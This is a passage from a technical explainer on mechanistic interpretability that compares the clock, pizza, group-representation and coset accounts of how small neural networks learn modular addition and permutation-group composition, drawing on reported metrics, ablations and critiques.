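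The circuits found in trained networks were more complicated than four absolute values. "The Clock and the Pizza" analyzed the weights of one network without attention, in which 44 hidden neurons served a single circle. For a point on the unit circle at angle t, the combined output of these neurons was close to 8cos(2t + 2), a cosine of the doubled angle with a fixed shift.

### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

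If two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. On the dial, the centre is the midpoint of 10 and 4, which add up to two o'clock, and also of 9 and 3, which add up to twelve. When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the correct answer then has only a small lead. The clock algorithm does not have this problem, because its scores do not depend on the difference between the inputs.

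Using several frequencies helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually not nearly opposite at another. For addition mod 13, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| takes these values:

| Difference between a and b | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 1.44 |
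| 4 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 1.45 |

At a difference of 6, the factor is 0.12 at frequency 1 but 0.97 at frequency 2. Frequency 2 is weakest at a difference of 3, where the factor at frequency 1 is 0.75. If the network weights the three frequencies equally, the last column is the correct answer's logit, which never falls below 1.44.

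Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embeddings of the constant-attention network to a single circle. Overall accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. They report 91.4 per cent accuracy with the six largest principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most), which they describe as three circles, but elsewhere they give 99.7 per cent for the three main circles. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with its six largest components.

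The need for several circles is not specific to the pizza algorithm. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, ran a similar test on a network that places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. The network could not do the task with one circle, still had a high loss with two, and had almost no loss with three. In any such network, extra frequencies help to separate the correct answer from its close competitors. In a pizza network, they also compensate when the two inputs are nearly opposite on one circle.

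Zhong and colleagues found another repair in the constant-attention network. Each of its three main circles had a companion at twice the frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza. On the companion circle, a and b are at the angles 2wa and 2wb, so their midpoint already lies on the line through w(a + b) and the network does not have to double anything. The companion contributes

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

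to the score of c. When the inputs are nearly opposite on the main circle, w(a − b) is close to 180 degrees and the first part, −cos(w(a − b)), is close to 1. The companion therefore supports the correct answer most strongly where the main circle supports it least. When a and b are equal, the companion counts against the correct answer, but the main circle is then at its strongest.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated the companion circles, this formula explained over 97 per cent of the variance in the logits. But removing the companions from the fully trained network lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. In another training run, removing one companion after 600 epochs lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that companions form early to compensate for the main circles' weakness and that weight decay later shrinks them.

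### Evidence from gradients and logits

Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics to tell the algorithms apart automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, measures whether small changes to the two input embeddings affect a logit in the same way. For a triple (a, b, c), they compute the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the embeddings of a and b, then take the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They average this over 100 random triples. The pizza algorithm adds the embeddings, so the gradients are equal. In the clock algorithm they generally differ, because each input's effect depends on the other input's position.

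Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues take the standard deviation of the correct logits among inputs with the same difference, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all inputs. The result is 0 if the difference determines the correct logit, and close to 1 if the difference has no effect on it. They give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for the pizza algorithm and 0.4 to 1 for the clock.

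| Metric | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The first row is weaker evidence for the pizza algorithm than it looks. With constant attention, the heads add the two inputs with equal weights, so the architecture makes the gradients nearly equal whatever the network learns. The high value rules out the clock formula but does not show what the network does instead. The second row is more informative because the architecture does not force the logits to depend on the difference in this way.

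The most direct evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who isolated each of the constant-attention network's three main circles and compared the resulting logits with both formulas for every combination of a, b and c. The pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3 per cent of the variance, and the clock formula 75.4 to 75.6 per cent. The clock formula fits fairly well because both formulas contain the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so the relevant evidence is the difference in fit.

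The network with ordinary attention fitted its own formula less closely. After circle isolation, its correct logits did not depend on a − b but did vary with a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the final comparison with c becomes imperfect when only one circle is left.

### Varying attention and width

The two networks are the ends of a continuous range. Zhong and colleagues defined an attention rate α between 0 and 1 and replaced each head's attention matrix M with

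$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 0 the attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is ordinary attention. They then trained many one-layer transformers with random attention rates, at first with a fixed width of 128 (the length of the embedding vectors) and later with widths from 32 to 512.

Among networks with circular embeddings and perfect validation accuracy, those with low attention rates mostly had pizza-like metrics and those with high rates mostly had clock-like ones. The change was fairly abrupt and came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues call it a phase transition and describe the boundary between the two regions as almost linear in attention rate and width. However, they drew the boundary with logistic regression, which produces a straight line when it separates points by two variables, so the direction of the slope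 is more informative than the straightness.

They attribute the slope to the relative strength of the network's parts. As the network widens, its linear layers become more capable because their vectors grow, but each attention weight is still a single number. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They did obtain a pizza network with ordinary attention at a width of 1,024 after several attempts, which supports the explanation. That network had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Its architecture did not impose the symmetry between the inputs, so training must have produced it.

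They also followed one network with ordinary attention through training. Early on, a pizza-like pattern appeared in its logits, then gradually disappeared. The phase transition persisted when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function called GeLU, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

However, removing attention does not always produce the pizza algorithm. Among the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained without attention, those that added the two embeddings first were pizza-like to varying degrees. One-layer networks that placed the embeddings side by side generally had very high distance irrelevance, and their logits resembled those of a clock without quite matching them. Chughtai and colleagues' simpler network also places its embeddings side by side, so the pizza results do not automatically apply to it.

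Some networks may use both algorithms. Since the metrics change continuously across the boundary, Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks near it have some circles that work as clocks and others that work as pizzas.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) computed gradient symmetricity on all triples instead of 100 and found that neither metric always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. In their paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they argue that clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm.

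### Networks without circular embeddings

Zhong and colleagues compared clocks and pizzas only among circular networks, which were a minority of those they trained. To identify these, they measured how closely each of the four largest principal components of a network's embeddings matched a single wave. They counted a network as circular if the average match was at least 99.5 per cent. The two networks they studied in detail scored about 99.8 per cent.

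Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed this test. Circular embeddings were rarer in deeper transformers, at 9.95 per cent with two layers, 11.55 per cent with three and 6.08 per cent with four. In some of the other networks, the numbers lay along a line or on a curve that looped through three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add, though some had the high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance typical of the pizza algorithm.

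The low percentages mean that Zhong and colleagues' detailed evidence applies to a minority of their networks. They do not show that two thirds of the one-layer networks use an entirely different method. The threshold is strict and applies to principal components, which only show how the embeddings vary overall. Ding and colleagues found that these components only loosely match the circles that a Fourier transform reveals, so an embedding made of several circles can fail the test if a component mixes waves from more than one of them.

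### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues ran the network on all inputs and compared the results with the formula, confirming that the neurons double the angle. This comparison did not explain why so many neurons, each with its own weights, produce the doubling together. Yip and colleagues explained this with an integral they found for transformers with constant attention.

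In full, each neuron's pre-activation is

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(t + \varphi)$$

where t is again w(a + b)/2 and φ is the neuron's own shift, or phase. The first factor is the same for all neurons at a given frequency, so its size can be taken outside the sum. (Its sign does not matter, because changing it only swaps neurons on opposite sides of the circle.) The neuron's output weight for c is cos(wc + 2φ).

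The integral becomes simple if one measures the angle from the midpoint's direction, using θ = t + φ. The output weight is then cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which expands into

$$\cos 2\theta\,\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \sin 2\theta\,\sin(w(a+b-c))$$

The sine part integrates to zero over a full circle, because ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) multiplied by the integral of ReLU(cos θ)cos 2θ, which is 2/3.

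The doubled phase in the output weights therefore doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues' formula with absolute values is a special case of the same sum, with eight neurons spaced 45 degrees apart. More neurons can make the approximation closer.

Yip and colleagues think an explanation of the layer should also reduce the computation needed to check it. They looked for an error bound that they could calculate from the weights in time proportional to the number of parameters, rather than running all 3,481 inputs through the network, which requires no understanding of it. Each neuron's rectangle under the curve has a width determined by the neuron's weights and a height equal to the curve's value at the neuron's phase. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can move from the top of each rectangle. Adding up these distances gives an error bound that holds for every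 a, b and c. They then added an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

In the network they studied most closely, this gave the following relative errors, where 1 is the error from assuming that the layer contributes nothing:

| | Frequency 12 | Frequency 18 | Frequency 21 | Frequency 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from all inputs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
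| Bound calculated from the weights | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, so the integral gives a useful bound for every input without running the network on them all. The bounds are still about ten to twenty times larger than the actual errors, mainly because the calculation assumes the worst case for each rectangle and cannot account for errors that cancel. A ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the bounds in the table apply only to the |x|/2 part. They do not guarantee that the network gives correct answers.

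The pattern was also less tidy in other networks. Of 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Among those 100, the output phases closely followed twice the input phases at every key frequency in 78 networks, and the phases passed Yip and colleagues' test for being roughly evenly spaced in 54. The integral therefore describes many constant-attention networks well, but not all of them.

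Yip and colleagues also found a problem with identifying the algorithm from the logits. In their main network, the clock formula fitted the complete logits better than the pizza formula, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. When they kept only the |x|/2 part of each ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85. The difference came from weaker waves in the neurons' inputs. In about 84 per cent of neurons across the networks, the second-strongest wave had twice the main frequency. These waves contribute a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b))cos(w(a + b − c)), which has the same form as Zhong and colleagues' accompanying pizza. This term strengthens the correct answer for nearly opposite inputs, so the logits depend less on a − b.

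A network can therefore average its inputs and double the angle, as in the pizza algorithm, and still produce logits that look like a clock's. Distance irrelevance is a weaker test as a result, because it uses only the logits. The close fit that Zhong and colleagues found for the pizza formula is consistent with this, because they isolated one circle at a time, which removed the companion's contribution. Their much stronger weight decay may also have reduced that contribution in the trained network.

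### What the pizza means for universality

Zhong and colleagues tested whether networks trained on well-understood tasks reliably rediscover known algorithms, and concluded that they do not always do so. Small changes to the architecture or the random starting weights can lead to a different algorithm on the same data, or to several imperfect copies running in parallel. They therefore recommend mapping the range of algorithms that networks learn under different conditions, which they call the algorithmic phase space, instead of explaining one network and assuming that others work the same way. They acknowledge that they studied only one task, and leave open how to recognise unfamiliar algorithms and how to separate several that run at once.

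On this reading, the results contradict strong universality even within modular addition. Differences in key frequencies do not contradict it in the same way, because two networks with different frequencies can still use the same procedure, whereas the clock and the pizza combine their inputs differently. However, both algorithms begin with points on a circle and end by comparing the angle of a + b with that of each candidate answer, so they differ only in the steps in between. Whether they count as two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed a description of an algorithm has to be.

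## The claim that networks learn group representations

The clock and pizza algorithms put numbers on a circle and add their angles. Rotations of the plane give the same result when combined in either order, which suits modular addition but not a group such as S₅, where the order of the inputs matters. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the rotations with larger matrices and obtained an algorithm that works for any finite group. They called it group composition via representations (GCR) and concluded that every network they trained uses it.

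### Composing group elements by multiplying matrices

GCR uses a group representation ρ and has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the character of abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

The score is therefore

$$\text{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \chi_\rho(abc^{-1})$$

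The element abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab. A character is largest at the identity, so no candidate can score higher than the correct answer. If ρ is faithful, no other candidate can tie with the correct answer.

In the card group S₃, take a = BAC and b = ACB, whose product is CAB. The two nontrivial irreps give these scores:

| Candidate c | abc⁻¹ | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
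| CAB (correct) | ABC | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ABC | CAB | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| BCA | BCA | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| BAC, ACB or CBA | a swap | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The standard irrep is faithful and is enough to identify the correct answer on its own. The sign irrep only separates even from odd rearrangements, so on its own it leaves three candidates tied for first place. Adding it to the standard irrep still helps, because it lowers the scores of the swaps, which otherwise have the next-highest scores. This increases the correct answer's lead from 2 to 3.

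In a network, the embeddings can store the matrices for step 1. Step 3 needs no nonlinearity, because the trace is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab):

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \sum_{i,j} \rho(ab)_{ij}\,\rho(c^{-1})_{ji}$$

As in the clock algorithm, the unembedding can store the part that depends on c as fixed weights, so only step 2 has to multiply two input-dependent numbers together.

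For modular addition, GCR becomes the clock algorithm, in which ρ(a) and ρ(b) are rotation matrices. The inverse of c is −c, so step 3 takes the trace of a rotation by w(a + b − c). This trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score. Each of the clock's frequencies corresponds to an irrep, and the network adds the characters of these irreps.

Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that the correctness of GCR is a theorem of representation theory, while its presence in trained networks is an empirical finding. The claim that networks learn GCR depends on what Chughtai and colleagues found inside their networks.

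### Evidence from a network trained on S₅

They studied one network in detail, the version without attention, trained on the 120 permutations of five objects. They chose a permutation group because every finite group is a subgroup of one, and argued that understanding composition in permutation groups is, in theory, enough to understand it in any finite group. This is true of the algorithm, but a network trained on another group might not learn the same algorithm.

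Six of the seven irreps of S₅ are nontrivial. The standard irrep comes from the shuffling matrices, as it does for S₃. It therefore has four dimensions, and its character is the number of objects a rearrangement leaves in place, minus 1. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign irrep gives the other four-dimensional irrep, sign-standard, as *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) explains.

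If the network uses GCR, its logits should be sums of characters. Chughtai and colleagues computed the logits for all 14,400 inputs and 120 candidate answers and correlated them with the character of each irrep. The correlation was 0.509 for sign, 0.767 for standard and zero for the others. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squared correlations add, and the two characters together explain 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Using only this approximation lowered the test loss by 70 per cent.

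The embeddings contain the same two irreps. The standard irrep accounts for 93.0 per cent of each embedding matrix and the sign irrep for 6.95 per cent, with nothing measurable left over. In an untrained network, their shares would be about 13 and 1 per cent. The unembedding is 84.5 per cent standard, 9.6 per cent sign and 6 per cent other irreps. Each of these matrices could have up to 120 independent directions, one per group element, but the two irreps span only 16 + 1 = 17.

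The neurons divide in the same way. Of the 128, 7 respond only to the sign irrep and 119 only to the standard irrep, while the other 2 are always off. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the neurons' outputs lies in directions that correspond to the matrix entries of a, of b and of ab:

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
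| 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

For the standard neurons, the part that GCR needs is only about a ninth of the total. This small share is not in itself a problem for the account. Half of what a ReLU puts out is a scaled copy of its input, which contains only separate contributions from a and b, so much of the variance will always come from those. What matters is which part the unembedding uses, and Chughtai and colleagues tested that with ablations:

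| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the sign ρ(ab) from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |

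Without the standard part, the network's loss is higher than the 4.79 it would get by guessing uniformly among the 120 answers. Without the sign part, it still answers well but with less confidence, as expected, since the sign irrep can only narrow the answer to 60 candidates. Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) directions had no effect on the loss, even though they make up three quarters of the standard neurons' variance.

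Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) themselves from the neurons, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard irrep. This is weaker evidence than the tiny error suggests, because they had first projected the neurons' outputs onto the space spanned by the matrix entries. Anything left after that projection had to be a combination of those entries. The result shows that all 16 entries were available, but not how the network produced them.

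### The unexplained multiplication step

Steps 1 and 3 correspond to weights that one can inspect directly. Step 2 takes place in the ReLU layer, and Chughtai and colleagues worked it out only for the sign irrep, whose matrices are the single numbers +1 and −1. Writing s for the sign of a and t for the sign of b, the calculation is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-s) = 2st$$

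If the signs agree, the first two terms add up to 2 and the other two are zero. If the signs differ, the last two terms add up to −2 and the first two are zero. Each term needs one neuron, and the unembedding supplies the minus signs. The network's seven sign neurons appear to form two copies of this circuit that share one neuron. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the circuit multiplies exactly only because each input can take only two values.

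The standard irrep is much harder. Each of the 16 entries of ρ(ab) is a sum of four products, so there are 64 products in all. Chughtai and colleagues expected the network to compute them "similarly". They noted that most of the entries in their matrices are 0, 1 or −1, and that four ReLUs can multiply such numbers exactly if a suitable constant is added to each input. They also suggested that networks might use an efficient method such as Strassen's, which multiplies matrices with fewer products. They did not identify either procedure in the trained weights, and the network seems too small for a direct extension of the sign circuit. Even Strassen's method needs 49 products for two 4 × 4 matrices, which would take 196 neurons at four per product. The network has only 119 neurons for the standard irrep, so it would have to share neurons between products or use another method.

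The other evidence cannot fill this gap, because a network could pass the same tests without multiplying matrices. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when ab moves the first object to the second place, and 0 otherwise. This output is one entry of the 5 × 5 permutation matrix for ab, and each entry of that matrix is a constant plus a combination of entries of the standard ρ(ab). A network could use 25 such neurons, one for each entry, to count how many objects ab and c put in the same place. The count equals the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus 1, so the logits would match GCR's prediction perfectly, and removing the ρ(ab) directions would ruin the network's performance.

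Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of cosets. When they plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, as Power and colleagues had done for output weights, the points clustered into cosets of a 12-element subgroup of S₅. Other runs gave cosets of other subgroups. They said it was hard to tell whether the pattern meant anything, because t-SNE involves randomness. Cosets play no part in GCR. Stander and colleagues later failed to replicate parts of the evidence for GCR and proposed a different account based on cosets.

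### Seven groups and two architectures

To find out whether the S₅ network was typical, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups. They used both the architecture without attention and the one-layer transformer, with four seeds for each combination of group and architecture. Two of the groups were addition mod 113 and addition mod 118. Two were dihedral groups, the rotations and reflections of a regular 59-sided polygon and of a regular 61-sided one. The others were S₅, S₆ and A₅, which consists of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects.

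They called an irrep "key" to a network if its character correlated with the logits above 0.005. In the networks without attention, the key irreps explained on average at least 99 per cent of the input tables for every group, and at least 93 per cent of the unembedding. The key irreps also explained 86 to 96 per cent of the variance in the neurons, with 9 to 13 per cent in the ρ(ab) directions. The results for the transformers were broadly similar. Removing ρ(ab) from the neurons made the average loss worse than guessing for every group and both architectures.

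The opposite test, keeping only ρ(ab), gave less uniform results. In the networks without attention, it lowered the average loss for all five noncommutative groups. But for addition mod 118, it raised the transformers' average loss from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.255, and the loss in one of the four reached 1.01. In a transformer trained on the symmetries of the 61-sided polygon, the loss rose from about 10⁻⁵ to 0.38. Chughtai and colleagues summarise the test as leaving performance unaffected, which is too strong for these transformers.

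The fit to the logits also varied widely. Characters explained 93 to 99 per cent of the variance for modular addition, but only 25 to 68 per cent for most of the other networks. Even on S₅, the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in detail was the best case:

| Network trained on S₅ | Key irreps, in the order learned | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, seed 1 | sign, sign-standard, standard, 5-dimensional (a) | 39.1% |
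| No attention, seed 2 (studied in detail) | sign, standard | 84.8% |
| No attention, seed 3 | sign, standard, 5-dimensional (b) | 59.9% |
| No attention, seed 4 | sign, standard | 59.3% |
| Transformer, seed 1 | sign, sign-standard | 62.9% |
| Transformer, seed 2 | sign, sign-standard | 73.5% |
| Transformer, seed 3 | sign, standard | 59.1% |
| Transformer, seed 4 | sign, standard | 59.1% |

Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to the ReLUs. If ReLUs multiply matrices only approximately, they leave behind terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b), which the unembedding cannot fully separate from ρ(ab). They suspect that modular addition avoids this problem because its waves have special orthogonality properties. The ablations on S₅ support part of this explanation. Removing everything except ρ(ab) improved the networks' performance, so the extra terms were not helping. But the explanation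 also depends on the ReLUs multiplying matrices, which Chughtai and colleagues had not demonstrated.

### Which irreps the networks learned

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks without attention on S₅, changing only the seed, and all of them grokked. The networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often. They learned sign-standard and the two five-dimensional irreps less often, at roughly equal rates, and never learned the six-dimensional irrep. Most networks had two key irreps, usually sign and standard, but some had more.

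This variation is better evidence against strong universality than the different frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. Relabelling the numbers can turn one frequency into another, but any relabelling of S₅ that preserves its multiplication table leaves every irrep unchanged. A network that learns the standard irrep and one that learns sign-standard have therefore found different solutions, even allowing for relabelling.

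The number of key irreps also varied. For addition mod 113, the networks without attention had 10 to 15 key frequencies, while the transformers had only 3 or 4 despite having more parameters. These counts can include several irreps that contribute almost nothing, because an irrep whose correlation with the logits is just above 0.005 counts as key but explains only 0.0025 per cent of their variance.

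Networks generally learned low-dimensional irreps first, though not always. In the S₅ network studied in detail, the sign irrep appeared around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. Another run grokked in two stages: its test loss fell once it had learned the standard irrep, levelled off while a five-dimensional irrep formed around epoch 100,000, and then fell again. Some networks with smaller hidden layers learned the sign irrep early and later discarded it, apparently freeing capacity for a larger irrep that generalised better.

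Chughtai and colleagues expected dimension to predict which irreps a network learns. A d-dimensional irrep has d² matrix entries to store, so a smaller one looks simpler. The smallest faithful irreps of S₅, standard and sign-standard, have four dimensions. The researchers expected networks to learn no larger irreps and to learn either of these two at random. Instead, networks often learned five-dimensional irreps, and they learned standard more often than sign-standard.

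That preference is odd because, as Chughtai and colleagues note, sign-standard performs better for the same total weight. The characters explain the difference. Under the standard irrep, the correct answer scores 4 and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2, because the swap leaves three objects in place. Under sign-standard, the swap's score becomes −2 and no wrong answer scores above 1, so the correct answer leads by 3 instead of 2. Wu and colleagues' later account suggests that standard is simpler in a different way, since the smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has 5 members for standard and 10 for sign-standard.

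Chughtai and colleagues still saw a loose statistical relation between an irrep's dimension and how often networks learned it, and thought a better measure of complexity might exist. The relation may depend on the setup, because He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, found that networks with squared activations tended to favour higher-dimensional irreps. Researchers still find out which irreps a network has learned only after training it. Levine lists the distribution of learned irreps across random seeds as an open mathematical problem, and treats Chughtai and colleagues' tables as data a solution must explain.

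### Weak universality and the periodic table

Chughtai and colleagues accepted weak universality and rejected the strong version. They claimed that a family of circuits is universal, with one circuit for each irrep of the group, and that each circuit carries out the three steps of GCR. Every network's circuits come from this family, but the seed and the architecture affect which ones it uses, how many, and in what order they form. They found only two of the six possible circuits for S₅ in their main network, and inferred that studying one network is not enough to explain how others behave.

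Part of this claim would hold for any network, because the Fourier transform for groups can describe any weights in terms of irreps. The informative findings are that the networks use few irreps, that the same irreps appear from the embeddings to the logits, and that each neuron specialises in one. Chughtai and colleagues demonstrated these patterns on several groups, but they inferred that all the networks multiply matrices. Without that inference, weak universality covers only which irreps the networks use, not how they compute with them.

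Chughtai and colleagues drew a more hopeful suggestion for interpretability from the weak version. Even if networks differ, researchers might compile a "periodic table" of the features that can occur, like the list of irreps for a group, and then check which of them a given network contains. Olah and colleagues had used the same image for the strongest form of universality. In Chughtai and colleagues' version, a network needs to contain only some of the entries, so researchers would have to examine many networks to fill in the table. They recommended checking explanations of language models across many models too, for example with MultiBERTs, a collection of similar models trained from different seeds.

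Such a table is unusually easy to compile for the group task because mathematicians can list every irrep before anyone trains a network. Nobody has a complete list of possible features for images or language, and examining more models cannot by itself show that a list is complete.

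## The coset reanalysis of permutation networks

Stander and colleagues set out to build on GCR by working out what individual neurons do. They trained 128 networks with 128 hidden neurons each on S₅, and 100 networks with 256 hidden neurons each on S₆. They used Chughtai and colleagues' architecture without attention and again trained each network on 40 per cent of the table.

They also found that the neurons' weights concentrated on particular irreps. But in the ordinary basis, with one weight per permutation, many neurons had only a few distinct weights, and the permutations that shared a weight formed a coset. This led them to a different algorithm, the coset circuit. The embeddings record which cosets each input belongs to, the hidden neurons test whether the product belongs to particular cosets, and the unembedding picks out the one permutation that fits all the results. No step multiplies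 matrices, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers.

### Two neurons that detect odd products

The simplest coset circuit uses the even permutations, which form a normal subgroup with two cosets, even and odd. Let s be the sign of the left input a and t the sign of the right input b, each +1 for even and −1 for odd. In one neuron that Stander and colleagues describe, the left input contributes −s and the right input contributes t, both multiplied by the same constant. Leaving out the constant, the neuron does this:

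| a | b | Product ab | Pre-activation, t − s | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | even | 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | even | 0 | 0 |
| odd | even | odd | 2 | 2 |
| even | odd | odd | −2 | 0 |

If the neuron fires, the product must be odd. If it outputs 0, the product may be even or odd, because the ReLU maps both 0 and −2 to 0. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires for the odd products where the first one doesn't. Their outputs sum to |s − t|, which is 0 for an even product and 2 for an odd one.

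Wu and colleagues write out the complete circuit. With u for the sign of a candidate answer, its score is

$$u - u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t) - u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s) = u\,s\,t$$

The score is +1 if the candidate has the same sign as the product and −1 otherwise. The first term does not depend on the inputs, so the constant that the network adds to each logit can supply it. The circuit needs two neurons, half as many as the four-ReLU version that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. Both versions multiply s by t, so the two accounts agree on the operation for the sign irrep, but they disagree about the larger irreps.

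### A neuron that compares two places

Most subgroups of S₅ are not normal, so knowing a coset that contains each input does not generally determine a coset of the product. But it does for certain pairs of cosets of conjugate subgroups, and most of the neurons use these pairs.

Suppose five objects are in places 1 to 5, and a neuron tests whether the product ab, which applies b first, moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If b moves that object to place p, and a moves whatever is in place q to place 1, then the object ends up in place 1 exactly when p = q. The neuron therefore only has to compare p and q.

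It can do this by giving each place its own value. Stander and colleagues' example uses the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the right input contributes these values for p = 1 to 5, and the left input contributes the same values with opposite signs for q = 1 to 5, the pre-activation is 2(q − p):

| | p = 1 (+4) | p = 2 (+2) | p = 3 (0) | p = 4 (−2) | p = 5 (−4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **q = 1 (−4)** | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 |
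| **q = 2 (−2)** | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| **q = 3 (0)** | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| **q = 4 (+2)** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **q = 5 (+4)** | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The two contributions cancel only on the diagonal, where p = q. This holds for any order of the five values, as long as they are all different and both inputs use the same order.

The 24 permutations b with the same p form a left coset of the subgroup that fixes place 5. The 24 permutations a with the same q form a right coset of the subgroup that fixes place 1. These subgroups are conjugate and share a coset, which consists of the 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1. On the table's diagonal, the product always lies in this shared coset. Everywhere else, it can be any of the other 96 permutations.

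The ReLU again removes half of the information. This neuron fires in the ten cells below the diagonal, where the product is always outside the coset, and is silent in the other fifteen. All cells contain equally many inputs, so when the neuron is silent, the product is in the coset only one time in three. Stander and colleagues write that a silent neuron means the product is "probably" in its coset, which is too strong for a single neuron like this one.

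Networks make up for this by using several neurons for the same coset. For example, a neuron with all the signs reversed fires in the ten cells above the diagonal, so both neurons are silent only when the product is in the coset. In the trained networks, Stander and colleagues found between one and fifteen neurons per coset, with a median of around four. When such a neuron fires, the unembedding lowers the scores of the permutations in its coset and raises the scores of the rest.

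### How 25 memberships identify a permutation

There are 25 tests of this kind for S₅, one for each card and each place it might end up. Suppose the product turns the row ABCDE into EDCBA. C is now in the third place, so that place's circuits for A, B, D and E fire, each ruling out one card, and its circuit for C does not. For each of the other places, the circuit that does not fire identifies the card there in the same way.

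This is enough to solve the task. Suppose each of the 25 circuits consists of two neurons with opposite signs, as above. Each candidate answer belongs to five of the 25 cosets, one for each object, and its score is minus the total output of the five corresponding circuits. The correct answer scores 0, because all five of its circuits output 0. Any other permutation puts at least two objects in the wrong place, so at least two of its circuits output 2 or more, and its score is at most −4.

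This construction uses 50 neurons, while multiplying the standard irrep's matrices with Strassen's method takes 196. Trained networks are less tidy, but the construction shows that they have more than enough neurons for a coset circuit.

Other subgroups can also supply the tests. S₅ has a 20-element subgroup, F₂₀, whose six conjugate copies have 36 cosets between them, and these also identify every permutation. The networks that Stander and colleagues trained often used a mixture of subgroups. Every network had a few neurons for the even permutations and at least a few for the subgroups that keep one object fixed. When a network relied mainly on one kind of subgroup, it was usually the kind that keeps one object fixed. Many networks also used a long list of other subgroups, with only one or two neurons for each.

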